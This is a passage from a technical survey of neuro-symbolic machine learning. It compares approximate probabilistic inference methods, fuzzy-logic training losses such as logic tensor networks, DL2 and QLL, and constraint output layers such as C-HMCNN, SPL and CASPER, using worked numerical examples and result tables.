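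Scallop, another system that combines networks with logic programs, can avoid some of this growth by keeping only the k most probable proofs of an answer. A proof is one way of deriving the answer, such as "4 and 9" for a sum of 13. In the addition task, dropping proofs makes the computed probability too low. When the network is confident and right, one proof has nearly all the probability, so the error is small. An untrained network that assigns every digit a probability of 0.1 gives each of the six proofs of 13 a probability of 0.01, so keeping only three of them halves the total from 0.06 to 0.03.

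*DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès et al., 2026) points out that k limits the number of proofs but not the error. Training rewards only the proofs that Scallop has kept, which are the ones the network already favoured. *EXPLAIN, AGREE, LEARN* (Verreet, De Smet et al., 2024) warns that this can reinforce false beliefs.

The approximation also doesn't always save time. When Maene and colleagues ran Scallop with k = 3, a pass through the training data took 52 seconds for one-digit numbers, compared with 242 seconds for DeepProbLog, which computes the exact probability. For two-digit numbers, Scallop took 601 seconds and was slower than DeepProbLog.

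### Learned estimates and compressed tables

A neural network can also learn to estimate the result of the count, as in *A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022). To create a training example, *A-NeSI* draws random probabilities for the digits, draws actual digits from those probabilities and adds them with the ordinary program. A second network then learns to predict the sum from the probabilities. This requires no images, so the number of examples is unlimited. The digit network trains on the real images and sums, with the second network in place of the circuit. The second network predicts the sum one digit at a time, so for 15-digit numbers it needs 152 outputs instead of about 2 × 10¹⁵.

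A-NeSI got 75.9% of sums of two 15-digit numbers right. A recogniser with 99% accuracy per digit would read all 30 digits correctly 74.0% of the time, so the approximation did little harm here. But the method gives no bound on its error, and errors in the second network distort the training of the first.

The 75.9% comes from applying the exact program to the recognised digits. When the second network predicted the sums itself, only 54.7% were right, so its estimates were good enough for training but far from exact. They were not good enough for training on a harder task, where a network had to work out from a picture of a 30-by-30 map how hard each square is to cross, with only the easiest route as a label. The method found 17.1% of the routes, which van Krieken and colleagues attribute to an inaccurate second network.

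In *CTSketch*, Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2025) derived an approximation from the program instead of learning one. They split a large program by hand into small ones and tabulated each small program's output for every input. To add four digits, for instance, one step adds them in pairs and the next adds the two results. They then compressed each table into a short sum of products. For addition the compression loses nothing, because a + b = a × 1 + 1 × b, so two products reproduce the whole table.

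The main version of CTSketch loses information between steps. It uses the compressed table to compute the expected value of each result, then passes on a distribution that peaks around that value. Suppose one image is equally likely to show a 0 or a 9, and the other certainly shows a 0. The expected sum is 4.5, so the next step receives a distribution centred on 4 and 5, although the sum can only be 0 or 9. Choi and colleagues prove a bound on the error from compression, but the proof assumes that the system rebuilds the full tables and does not cover the use of expected values. At test time they run the original program on the most probable digits, so the answers always follow from those digits.

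For addition with 15-digit numbers, CTSketch took 1.70 seconds on average to pass through the training data, compared with 52.72 seconds for A-NeSI, and the two were similarly accurate. Choi and colleagues also trained a network using only the totals of 1,024 digits as labels. It learned to read 93.69% of the digits correctly, but only 2.73% of the totals were right, since a single misread digit usually makes the total wrong. Much of this success depends on the decomposition, which gives the system the kind of structure that DeepProbLog's addition program leaves out. Someone has to find a decomposition for each new task, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible for complex tasks.

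### Bounds from samples and from search

EXAL, Verreet and colleagues' method, samples explanations, which are complete assignments that satisfy the formula. It sets one variable at a time at random and fills in the values that follow from each choice. Under the exactly-one rule, for example, setting A to true forces B and C to be false. If a choice leads to a contradiction, the sampler goes back and tries another. It can also lower the chance of repeating earlier choices, so that the samples cover more possibilities. EXAL then weights each explanation by the probability the network gives it and trains the network on the explanations as if they were labels.

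The probabilities of the sampled explanations add up to a lower bound on the probability that the rule holds. Subtracting the probabilities of sampled assignments that break the rule from 1 gives an upper bound. In the example with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, suppose the sampler has found "only A" and "only C". The rule holds with probability at least 0.336 + 0.056 = 0.392. If the sampler has also found that the rule fails when no label is true (0.224) and when only A and B are true (0.144), the probability is at most 1 − 0.368 = 0.632. The exact value, 0.488, lies between the bounds, which meet there once the sampler has found every assignment.

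Verreet and colleagues timed EXAL and A-NeSI on the same hardware:

| Digits per number | A-NeSI, training time | EXAL, training time | A-NeSI, sums correct | EXAL, sums correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.7 min | 51.4 min | 95.96% | 95.82% |
| 4 | 198.2 min | 74.8 min | 92.56% | 91.77% |
| 15 | 1,979.9 min | 198.6 min | 75.90% | 73.27% |

The accuracies for A-NeSI come from its own paper. EXAL is slightly less accurate but trains up to ten times faster. It is also the competitor that found 80.85% of the routes on the 30-by-30 maps in the comparison with diffusion models, after 84 minutes of training. Sampling works well there because many different costs lead to the same route, and roughly correct costs are still useful for training. Verreet and colleagues expect poor results when there are very many explanations and only one is informative. Finding even one explanation can also be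 slow, since it is as hard as satisfiability.

DPNL instead searches systematically, fixing the variables one by one and checking after each step whether the values so far already determine the answer. If they do, it can accept or reject all the remaining combinations at once. This computes the exact probability without first building a complete formula or circuit.

ApproxDPNL stops the same search early and reports an interval, which starts out as 0 to 1. In the exactly-one example, the search might first look at the cases in which A is true. If B is also true, the rule fails whatever C is, so the upper limit falls by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If B is false and C is true, the rule also fails, and the upper limit falls by another 0.084. If B and C are both false, the rule holds, and the lower limit rises to 0.336. The interval now runs from 0.336 to 0.736. Its width, 0.4, is the probability of the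 unexamined cases, in which A is false. The midpoint, 0.536, is within 0.2 of the exact probability.

A user can stop the search at a chosen error or after a chosen time, and the interval will still contain the exact probability. Neither Scallop nor A-NeSI can guarantee this. Valentin and colleagues compared the methods on multi-digit addition. The table gives the share of correct sums and the average reasoning time per training example.

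| Method | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (exact) | 91.0%, 0.478 s | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| DPNL (exact) | 91.0%, 0.030 s | 87.4%, 0.478 s | 83.2%, 6.134 s | timed out |
| Scallop (best proofs) | 82.6%, 0.024 s | 75.2%, 0.952 s | timed out | timed out |
| A-NeSI (prediction only) | 88.5%, 0.027 s | 78.0%, 0.017 s | 59.3%, 0.022 s | 70.2%, 0.014 s |
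| ApproxDPNL (time limit) | 91.2%, 0.006 s | 86.4%, 0.027 s | 82.7%, 0.265 s | 72.3%, 1.945 s |

A-NeSI's accuracy is low here because training was short. In its own paper, it reached 92.6% on four digits after many more passes through the data. All methods trained longer on eight digits, which is why A-NeSI did better there than on four. A-NeSI's reasoning time hardly changes with the length of the numbers, whereas the search takes longer with every digit. ApproxDPNL's result on eight digits varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points.

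An interval guaranteed to contain the probability can still be too wide to be useful. In one task, the system judged whether a 4-by-4 grid of handwritten digits was a valid Sudoku. With a limit of 0.06 seconds per example, its accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing. With 0.08 seconds it was 88%, and longer limits added little. The guarantee holds at every time limit, but users can't predict from it how much time per example the network needs in order to learn.

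### Why the symbolic part need not be differentiable

Neural networks learn by following derivatives, but a program that adds whole numbers or finds the shortest route has no useful derivatives. When its input changes slightly, its output either stays the same or jumps. Marra and colleagues list as a misconception the belief that every symbolic component therefore needs a smooth substitute.

Training requires the derivative of the probability that the rule holds with respect to the network's outputs. That probability is a sum of products of those outputs, and the rule only determines which products are in the sum. In the exactly-one example, if A is true, B and C must both be false, so the rule holds with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If A is false, exactly one of B and C must be true, which has probability 0.38. The derivative with respect to p(A) is the difference, 0.18, so raising p(A)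 by 0.01 raises the probability that the rule holds by 0.0018. A system has to find which assignments satisfy the rule, but it does not have to differentiate the rule itself.

Other methods do not need the full sum either. EXAL samples explanations and uses them as labels, so only the network has to be differentiated. Marra and colleagues also describe methods that run an ordinary solver several times on slightly altered inputs and use the differences in its solutions to guide training.

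The symbolic part need not be a program that anyone can inspect. Choi and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 for it in two of their tasks. In one, an image network predicted features of a leaf, and GPT-4 named the species from those features. CTSketch needed only a table of GPT-4's answers to train the image network.

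## Logic tensor networks and other fuzzy-logic methods

Fuzzy-logic methods apply arithmetic versions of "and", "or" and "not" directly to a rule as written, which avoids the computation needed to compile it into a circuit. They produce a degree of truth between 0 and 1, which generally differs from the probability that the rule holds.

Logic tensor networks are a prominent system of this kind. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez introduced them in 2016 and published a much fuller version with Samy Badreddine and Michael Spranger in 2022.

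### From formulas to numbers

The system's language, Real Logic, looks like first-order logic, but every symbol stands for something a computer can calculate with. A constant, which names one object, stands for a vector, such as the pixel values of a photograph. A predicate such as "cat" stands for a network that takes a vector and outputs a number between 0 and 1. A variable stands for a list of objects, usually the current batch of training examples.

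For the connectives, the 2022 version recommends product logic. If u and v are the truth values of two statements, then

- "not u" is 1 − u,
- "u and v" is uv,
- "u or v" is u + v − uv,
- "u implies v" is 1 − u + uv.

When u and v are 0 or 1, these operations agree with ordinary logic.

To evaluate "for every image x, if x shows a cat, then x shows an animal", the system computes the implication for each image and then combines the results. Taking the minimum would make the rule only as true as its worst case, and taking the mean would let many good cases hide a bad one. Logic tensor networks use a compromise, the p-mean-error:

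A(u₁, …, uₙ) = 1 − ( (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − uᵢ)^p )^(1/p).

Here 1 − uᵢ measures how far case i is from being fully true. Suppose the rule has truth values 1, 1, 1 and 0.2 on four images, and p = 2. The errors are 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, and the mean of their squares is 0.16. The square root of that is 0.4, so the result is 0.6, which is between the minimum truth value of 0.2 and the mean of 0.8. Setting p = 1 gives the mean, and a larger p brings the result closer to the minimum (0.37 for p = 6).

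"For all" is therefore closer to "for nearly all". If 99 images satisfy the rule fully and one has a truth value of 0.2, the result for p = 2 is 0.92. This is convenient for rules with exceptions, but it understates violations of rules that should have no exceptions. "There exists" uses a similar average, ((1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ^p)^(1/p), which equals the mean at p = 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows.

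Labels enter the system as formulas too. Carraro, Serafini and Aiolli (2024), in *LTNtorch*, train a classifier on two of them: every image in a batch of dogs shows a dog, and no image in a batch of cats does. All the formulas together form the knowledge base K, and training looks for the network weights θ that make it as true as possible:

θ* = argmax_θ SatAgg_{φ ∈ K} G_θ(φ).

G_θ(φ) is the truth value of formula φ when the networks have weights θ, and SatAgg combines the values of all the formulas, usually with the p-mean-error again. The loss is 1 minus this combined value, so all the rules are soft constraints. If the two formulas have truth values 0.9 and 0.6, the satisfaction for p = 2 is 0.71 and the loss is 0.29. Each formula counts once, however many examples it covers. Some other systems, such as KENN, learn a weight for each rule.

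### Several truth values for one rule

Fuzzy logic has many versions of "implies" that agree when the inputs are 0 or 1 and differ in between. The table shows four of them for the blurry photograph, with c = p(cat) = 0.7 and a = p(animal) = 0.4. The last two columns give the derivatives of the truth value. Training increases the truth value, so it lowers a variable with a negative derivative and raises one with a positive derivative.

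| Implication | Truth value of cat → animal | Result | Derivative for "cat" | Derivative for "animal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach (product logic) | 1 − c + ca | 0.58 | −0.6 | +0.7 |
| Kleene-Dienes | max(1 − c, a) | 0.4 | 0 | +1 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − c + a, 1) | 0.7 | −1 | +1 |
| Gödel | 1 if c ≤ a, otherwise a | 0.4 | 0 | +1 |

The Reichenbach result equals the probability that the rule holds under the independence assumption, because each variable occurs only once in the formula. Its negative logarithm is the semantic loss. Kleene-Dienes changes only the larger of "not cat" (0.3) and "animal" (0.4). Łukasiewicz changes both by the same amount until p(cat) no longer exceeds p(animal).

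That stopping point has an advantage, because the rule requires only that p(cat) is no higher than p(animal). When both outputs are 0.5 for the dark shape that could be a cat or a cushion, Łukasiewicz logic gives the rule a truth value of 1, so it doesn't push the network towards false confidence as the semantic loss does. Łukasiewicz logic agrees with probability for this rule, but not for others.

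### Equivalent formulas with different truth values

If A and B are independent and the network gives each a probability of 0.5, the rule that exactly one of them is true holds with probability 0.5. We can write this rule as two clauses or as a choice between two cases. In Łukasiewicz logic, "u and v" is max(u + v − 1, 0) and "u or v" is min(u + v, 1). Gödel logic uses min(u, v) and max(u, v) instead.

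| Logic | (A ∨ B) ∧ (¬A ∨ ¬B) | (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B) |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 | 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.4375 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 0 |
| Gödel | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Product logic gives the wrong value because it treats the two parts of the formula as independent, but they share variables. Gödel logic gives the right value here, but it also gives "A or not A", which is always true, a truth value of 0.5. The semantic loss is the same however a rule is written.

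The difference also affects what the network learns, so two people who wrote the same rule in different ways would train their networks towards different goals. In Łukasiewicz logic, the clause version simplifies to 1 − |A + B − 1|, which is highest when the two outputs add up to 1. The other version simplifies to |A − B|, which is highest when one output is 1 and the other is 0.

With three labels, the clause version of the exactly-one rule can be fully true even when the rule cannot hold. If all three outputs are 0.5, every clause has a Łukasiewicz truth value of 1. But if exactly one label applies, the three probabilities must add up to 1, and these add up to 1.5.

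Quantified statements that are equivalent in ordinary logic can also get different truth values. Logic tensor networks let users restrict "for all" to objects that meet a condition, which in ordinary logic is the same as saying that the condition implies the statement for every object. Suppose the statement has truth values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 for three objects, and only the second and third meet the condition. With a plain mean, the restricted version gives (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75. The implication version gives (1 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 0.83, because the implication is fully true for the first object, which doesn't meet the condition.

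### Where the training signal disappears

A truth value is useful for training only if its derivatives point towards a sensible correction. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) examined the derivatives of the common fuzzy-logic operations and found many of the operations unsuitable for training.

The Łukasiewicz conjunction is often flat. If two statements have truth values 0.7 and 0.2, their conjunction is 0, and it stays 0 after a small change to either value, so it gives no training signal. For n statements, only a fraction 1/n! of all possible inputs gives a training signal, which for ten statements is about one in 3.6 million.

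Gödel's minimum and maximum almost always have a signal, but it reaches only one input at a time. If "for all" is a minimum, the whole signal from the rule that all ravens are black goes to the least black raven in the data, which may be an outlier, such as a raven covered in red paint. Training can also get stuck, as it does on (A ∨ B) ∧ (¬A ∨ C) when A, B and C start with truth values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The formula's value is that of A, so training raises A. Once A passes 0.5, the formula's value becomes that of ¬A, and training lowers A again. Training never changes B or C, although raising either would help. From random starting values, van Krieken and colleagues reached the best solution for this formula in only 88.8% of cases.

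Product logic has smoother derivatives, but the derivative of uv with respect to u is v, so the gradient is small when both statements are nearly false, which is when the network's outputs most need correcting. Taking logarithms solves this for a long list of statements, because the derivative of log u is 1/u, which is large when u is small.

The product version of "or" has a different bias. If A and B both start at 0, training raises them equally until both are 1, although one would be enough. In an experiment by Serafini, d'Avila Garcez and their co-authors, all ten runs of training on "A or B" ended with both at 1. Anyone who looked only at those solutions would wrongly conclude that A follows from "A or B". The researchers found the counterexample by training the system to satisfy the rule while making A as false as possible.

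Implications are also difficult because a violated one can be repaired in more than one way. If a network labels an object as a raven but not black, the object may really be black, or it may not be a raven. Van Krieken and colleagues argue that the second explanation is usually right, because most objects are neither ravens nor black. The Gödel implication can never correct the "raven" label, because it only ever raises the truth value of "black". The Łukasiewicz implication always changes both truth values by the same amount.

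The Reichenbach implication has strong derivatives even where the rule already holds. For an object that is certainly neither black nor a raven, the derivative with respect to "raven" is −1, the largest possible magnitude. A dataset full of such objects would keep pushing "raven" down. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) describes the sigmoidal implication, a modified version with much smaller derivatives in these cases.

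Van Krieken and colleagues got the largest improvement in their experiments from combinations of operations that do not satisfy the usual laws of logic. The network still learns from the formula which outputs belong together, but the loss no longer corresponds to any standard fuzzy logic.

### Quantifiers, low cost and contradictory facts

In return, fuzzy methods can handle rules about many objects with little computation. The 2022 paper includes a small example with fourteen people, some of whom smoke, have cancer or are friends. One rule, that friends of smokers smoke, has 14 × 14 = 196 cases, one for each ordered pair of people. A logic tensor network computes a truth value for each case and averages them. An exact method would need a circuit or a search, because many of the cases depend on whether the same person smokes.

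The facts in this example also contradict the rules. One person smokes and does not have cancer, but under another rule smoking causes cancer. No assignment satisfies all the facts and rules, so the probability that the whole knowledge base holds is zero, and the semantic loss would be infinite. The fuzzy version still has a best compromise. The system learned five numbers to represent each person, slightly altered the given facts about two people, and partly violated the rule about friends. It also inferred that the smokers in a second group had cancer, which was not among the given facts. This tolerance is useful when rules are rough generalisations, but the overall satisfaction doesn't show which rule was violated.

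### Learning digits from sums

The 2022 paper also repeats DeepProbLog's handwritten-digit addition task. The only rule in the knowledge base is that, for every training example with images x and y and sum n, there are digits d₁ and d₂ with d₁ + d₂ = n such that x shows d₁ and y shows d₂.

If the sum is 3, four pairs of digits are possible. The system multiplies the network's outputs for the two digits in each pair, then combines the four products using the average that represents "there exists". With exponent 1, the result is the probability that DeepProbLog computes, divided by four, so the two systems are trained toward almost the same goal on this task. But the truth value is hard to interpret. If the network is certain that it sees a 1 and a 2, the rule's truth value is only 0.25 with exponent 1, because the other three pairs are false, and 0.79 with exponent 6.

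A high exponent early in training is harmful because it favours whichever pair the untrained network happens to score highest. Keeping the exponent at 2 throughout gave poor results, and the researchers got their best results by raising it gradually from 1 to 6. They compared the system with DeepProbLog and with an ordinary network that predicts the sum directly. The table gives the percentage of correct sums on test data for different numbers of training examples.

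| Method | One digit, 30,000 | One digit, 3,000 | Two digits, 15,000 | Two digits, 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.95 | 70.59 | 47.19 | 2.07 |
| Logic tensor network | 98.04 | 93.49 | 95.37 | 88.21 |
| DeepProbLog | 97.20 | 92.18 | 95.16 | 87.21 |

The rule helped most when there were few examples or many possible sums. Logic tensor networks matched DeepProbLog, but the comparison favors them. Training got stuck in about one run in five, and the researchers averaged only the best ten of fifteen runs for both the logic tensor network and the ordinary network. They took DeepProbLog's figures from the DeepProbLog paper.

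The calculation was fast, taking 3.44 milliseconds on a GPU for 32 pairs of single digits, against 1.45 for the ordinary network. The system avoids compilation, but it still lists every pair of numbers with the right sum, and the number of pairs grows as the numbers get longer.

### DL2 and neural probabilistic soft logic

Many useful rules compare numbers, such as "the score for the correct label is the highest". Fischer and colleagues designed DL2 for such rules in 2019. As *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) explains, DL2 gives a true statement the value 0 and a false one a positive value. The statement "u is at most v" has the value max(u − v, 0). DL2 adds the values of statements joined by "and" and multiplies the values of those joined by "or".

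If we write cat → animal as "p(cat) is at most p(animal)", its loss for the photograph is 0.3. The loss for "p(animal) is at least 0.5" is 0.1. To require both statements, we add their losses and get 0.4. To require at least one, we multiply them and get 0.03. The sum is zero only if both losses are zero, and the product is zero if at least one is, so the combined loss is zero exactly when the rule holds. Its derivatives are then zero too.

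Neural probabilistic soft logic uses Łukasiewicz operations and also applies the rules when it makes predictions. Each rule has a weight and a penalty for falling short of full truth, and the system chooses the final truth values with the lowest total penalty. Suppose the network outputs 0.7 for "cat" and 0.4 for "animal", and the penalties are the squared distance of each final value from the network's output and the square of any amount by which "cat" exceeds "animal". With equal weights, the final values are 0.6 for "cat" and 0.5 for "animal". A heavier weight on the rule moves both towards 0.55. Because these penalties are convex, an efficient solver can find the minimum even for large problems, but the rules remain soft.

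### A comparison from 2026

In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) tested their own proposal, quantitative linear logic (QLL), against DL2, four fuzzy logics, and a measure that Varnai and Dimarogonas had developed for signal temporal logic (STL, a logic for statements about signals over time).

In QLL, a rule with a value of 0 or below holds, and higher values mean a worse violation. "And" is a smooth version of the maximum:

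u and v = (1/p) log(e^(pu) + e^(pv)).

For violations of 0.3 and 0.1 and p = 5, the result is 0.36, and about 73% of the training signal goes to the larger violation and 27% to the smaller. Varnai and Dimarogonas had proved that no definition of "and" can always pass a training signal to both parts, give the same result however the statements are grouped, and also make "u and u" equal to u, so QLL drops the last property.

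The researchers wanted each rule to hold for a test image and every slightly altered version of it. During training, they searched for the altered image that broke the rule most and penalised the network for it. Afterwards they used Marabou, a program that can prove statements about small networks, to check whether any altered version broke the rule. The table gives the percentage of test images for which Marabou proved that none did, averaged over five runs. Like QLL, STL has an adjustable smoothness, and the table uses a setting of 5 for both.

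| Rule | No rule in training | DL2 | Best fuzzy logic | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of two opposite die faces is visible | 6.2 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
| Two opposite die faces are never both visible | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.9 | 73.5 | 69.7 |
| The correct digit has the highest score | 0.0 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.0 |
| Clothing outscores footwear, and vice versa | 19.0 | 31.0 | not reported | 25.8 | 87.2 |

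STL did slightly better than QLL on one of the dice rules in this table, and the two tied on a further rule that contains no "and" or "or", so Flinkow and colleagues' conclusion that QLL was consistently better than the alternatives is too strong. The results also varied widely, with standard deviations of 23.2 percentage points for QLL's 46.0% on the digits and 10.3 for its 14.7% on the dice. The dice dataset has only 340 photographs, and the networks are tiny because proofs about larger ones take too long. The clearest result is that the four fuzzy logics did barely better than training without the rule. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether this is because of the logics' operations or their restriction to values between 0 and 1.

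The outcome may also depend on the rule's weight in the loss. An earlier study, *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023), found that this weight had a large influence and was difficult to tune. The 2026 comparison used one formula to set the weight for all the logics, balancing the sizes of the two training signals, and did not tune it for each logic.

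Flat derivatives can also make a network look safer than it is. Researchers attacked a network trained with Łukasiewicz logic on the exactly-one rule for dice. A search guided by the same logic found no violation for 92.2% of the test images, but that share fell to 27.0% when QLL guided the search. Marabou could prove the rule for only 5.9%.

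## Output layers that cannot break a rule

A penalty in the loss makes violations rarer but still possible. A constraint layer, placed after the network's last ordinary layer, changes the output so that no input can produce a forbidden combination. For the blurry photograph, with p(cat) = 0.7 and p(animal) = 0.4, the layer could do this in several ways, which can lead to different labels.

### Raising the parent label

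The simplest layers handle hierarchies, in which every rule has the form cat → animal. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) introduced such a layer in a network called C-HMCNN. The layer's output for a label is the highest of the network's values for that label and every label below it. If the network gives "cat" 0.7 and "animal" 0.4, the layer keeps "cat" at 0.7 and raises "animal" to 0.7. The output for "cat" can never exceed the output for "animal", so whenever "cat" passes a cut-off, "animal" passes it too.

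Lowering "cat" to min(0.7, 0.4) = 0.4 would also satisfy the rule, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the photograph would then get neither label. Raising the parent score instead lets a network that recognises cats well give them a low "animal" score, which the layer then corrects. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz tested this on points in a plane, with one class inside a small rectangle and a parent class covering both that rectangle and a larger one. When the rectangles were apart, the network relied on the layer for the parent label at every point in the small rectangle. It did so for 85% of the points when the rectangles partly overlapped, and for none when the small rectangle lay inside the large one.

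The layer needs a loss designed for it. Suppose the network outputs 0.3 for "cat" and 0.1 for "animal" on a picture of a dog, where the correct labels are "animal" and "not cat". The layer raises "animal" to 0.3. If we apply ordinary cross-entropy to the layer's outputs, the derivative is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3 = −1.9 for "cat" and 0 for "animal". Training moves against the derivative, so it raises "cat" even though that label is wrong, because "animal" gets its value from "cat". With ten correct labels above "cat" (mammal, vertebrate and so on), training would keep raising "cat" until it reached 0.91.

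C-HMCNN's loss avoids this. When a label applies to an image, the loss ignores the values of any sublabels that don't apply. It therefore uses the value 0.1 for "animal", and the derivatives become +1.4 for "cat" and −10 for "animal", both with the right sign. In a synthetic test with nine related classes, the new loss raised the area under the precision-recall curve (maximum 1) from 0.938 to 0.974.

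### From hierarchies to other formulas

Hierarchies cover few of the rules for a system like a self-driving car. Of the 243 rules in ROAD-R, the dataset of driving videos, only one has the form A → B. Another 214 forbid two labels from applying together, such as red and green for the same traffic light. Two require at least one label from a list, and the other 26 are rules like "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist".

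Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six video networks without these rules. The networks broke the rules most often with a high cut-off, when up to 99% of predictions broke at least one. The researchers then built 54 variants that used the rules in the loss, on the output or in both places. For each of the six networks, at least one variant was more accurate than the original and satisfied every rule. The best variant was still more accurate than the original network when the test required more precisely placed boxes (an average precision of 17.27 against 15.98).

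Taking a maximum cannot enforce a rule like "not both red and green". In *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021), Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore extended their layer to rules with several conditions, such as "if A and not B, then C". Giunchiglia and colleagues note in their 2022 survey that this version requires the rules to be stratified, roughly meaning that no label may depend on its own absence through a chain of rules. The layer's 2024 successor, CCN+, accepts any requirement in propositional logic, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025).

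For each label, these layers compute an interval of allowed values from the labels already set. If the network's value lies outside the interval, they move it to the nearest endpoint. Under the rule "not both red and green", a value of 0.8 for red limits green to at most 0.2.

### Deleting the invalid combinations

The semantic probabilistic layer (SPL) of Ahmed and colleagues works on whole combinations of labels. It sets the probability of every invalid combination to zero and divides the others by their total:

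p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y q(y | x) · c(y).

Here x is the input, y is a combination of labels, q is the distribution the network produces, and c(y) is 1 if y satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. For the photograph with independent labels, Z is 0.58.

| Cat | Animal | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.28 | 0.483 |
| true | false | 0.42 | 0 |
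| false | true | 0.12 | 0.207 |
| false | false | 0.18 | 0.310 |

The most likely combination is now "cat and animal". SPL has to return a whole combination because applying a cut-off to each label separately can select an unlikely combination or even an invalid one. Here the new probability of "cat" is 0.483 and that of "animal" is 0.690, so a cut-off of 0.5 would select "animal but not cat", the least likely of the three valid combinations. If the rule is instead that exactly one of three labels applies, and each has a probability of 1/3, the same cut-off selects none of them, which breaks the rule.

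If the photograph does show a cat, the SPL loss is −log 0.483 = 0.728. This is the ordinary loss on the two labels, −log 0.28 = 1.273, minus the semantic loss, 0.545, so SPL subtracts the term that Xu and colleagues add. Training with SPL adds no penalty for putting probability on the forbidden row, because the layer deletes it. Removing the layer after training would therefore lose the benefit of the rule.

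SPL represents both q and the rule as circuits, and the computation takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. In one test, Ahmed and colleagues used a mixture of several independent distributions as q. The network was given a 12-by-12 map from the computer game Warcraft II and had to output the route with the lowest total weight from the top-left corner to the bottom-right.

| Method | Exact match | Consistency | Single outputs correct |
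|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 55.0% | 56.9% | 97.7% |
| With semantic loss | 59.4% | 61.2% | 97.7% |
| With SPL | 78.2% | 100% | 96.3% |

SPL got slightly fewer individual outputs right because it had to return a complete route even when it chose the wrong one, and that route could differ from the correct one in many places. The other two networks could return a nearly correct route with a gap in it. On the smaller tasks from 2018, SPL also beat the best loss-based method, the semantic loss with the entropy term. Exact match rose from 30.1% to 37.6% on the grid paths and from 18.2% to 20.8% on the sushi rankings.

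Ahmed and colleagues also compared SPL with C-HMCNN on twelve datasets, with hierarchies of 56 to 4,130 labels. Both layers always obey the hierarchy, so rule-breaking can't explain any difference in their accuracy. SPL predicted the whole label set correctly more often on eleven datasets and about equally often on the twelfth. The largest gap was on images of microscopic algae, where SPL got 58.7% of the label sets right and C-HMCNN got 48.2%. C-HMCNN usually got slightly more individual labels right.

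### Rules about numbers

Some rules concern quantities, such as "the value is below 2 or above 5". In *MultiplexNet* (2021), Hoernle and colleagues write a rule as a list of alternatives joined by "or" and give each alternative its own output function. In this example, one function can only produce numbers below 2 and the other only numbers above 5. The network also chooses which alternative to use, so its output always satisfies at least one. This works when the list is short, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that the rule for Warcraft routes would need trillions of alternatives.

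*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind SPL to continuous quantities. Its layer, PAL, accepts any combination of linear inequalities, which can describe the parts of a map where a pedestrian can walk. In one of the paper's examples, the rule removes a triangle of area 0.5 from a square with sides of length 2. If a network spreads its probability evenly over the square, the density is 0.25 everywhere, and 12.5% of the probability falls in the triangle. PAL sets the density in the triangle to zero and divides the density elsewhere by the remaining probability, 0.875, which raises it to 0.286.

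Computing the 0.875 requires an integral instead of a sum, and computing such integrals is #P-hard in general. PAL represents the distribution with polynomials and cuts the allowed region into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, over which it can integrate exactly. It does this once before training and reuses the result for every input. The amount of computation grows with the number of pieces, the degree of the polynomials and the number of dimensions.

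### Fixing one variable at a time

SPL needs a circuit for the whole rule, which can be too large to build. Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, replaced it with a series of small corrections. The user puts the variables in some order, and the layer goes through them one by one. For each variable, it works out which values the rule still allows after the earlier choices. If the network's top value is among them, the layer leaves the probabilities alone. Otherwise it picks the allowed value with the highest probability and projects the probabilities, meaning that it moves them to the nearest point at which this value comes first. (It uses a fast approximation of the projection, which never changes the value it picks.)

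If the layer handles "cat" first, it keeps the probability of 0.7 and labels the photograph "cat". The rule then allows only "animal", but the network gives "animal" 0.4 and "not animal" 0.6. The layer moves these to the nearest probabilities that favor "animal", just over 0.5 and just under 0.5, so the final answer is "cat and animal".

Choosing values this way could lead to a dead end. Suppose the rules are A ∨ C and B ∨ ¬C, and the order is A, B, C. If the layer made both A and B false, C would have to be true and false at once. Before training, CASPER prevents this by combining the rules that share a later variable. From these two it derives A ∨ B, so once A is false, B has to be true. This preparation can take exponential time if the rules link a variable to many earlier ones, and the number of links depends on the variable order.

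The order can also change the answer. If "animal" comes first, the layer makes it false because 0.4 is below 0.5, and then has to make "cat" false as well. The photograph gets neither label, although "cat and animal" is more probable (0.483 against 0.310 for neither label, after SPL's division).

The difference can be much larger. Take the rule "not both A and B", with p(A) = 0.51 and p(B) = 0.99. If the labels are independent, the valid combinations have these probabilities:

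- A without B: 0.51 × 0.01 = 0.0051
- B without A: 0.49 × 0.99 = 0.4851
- neither: 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049

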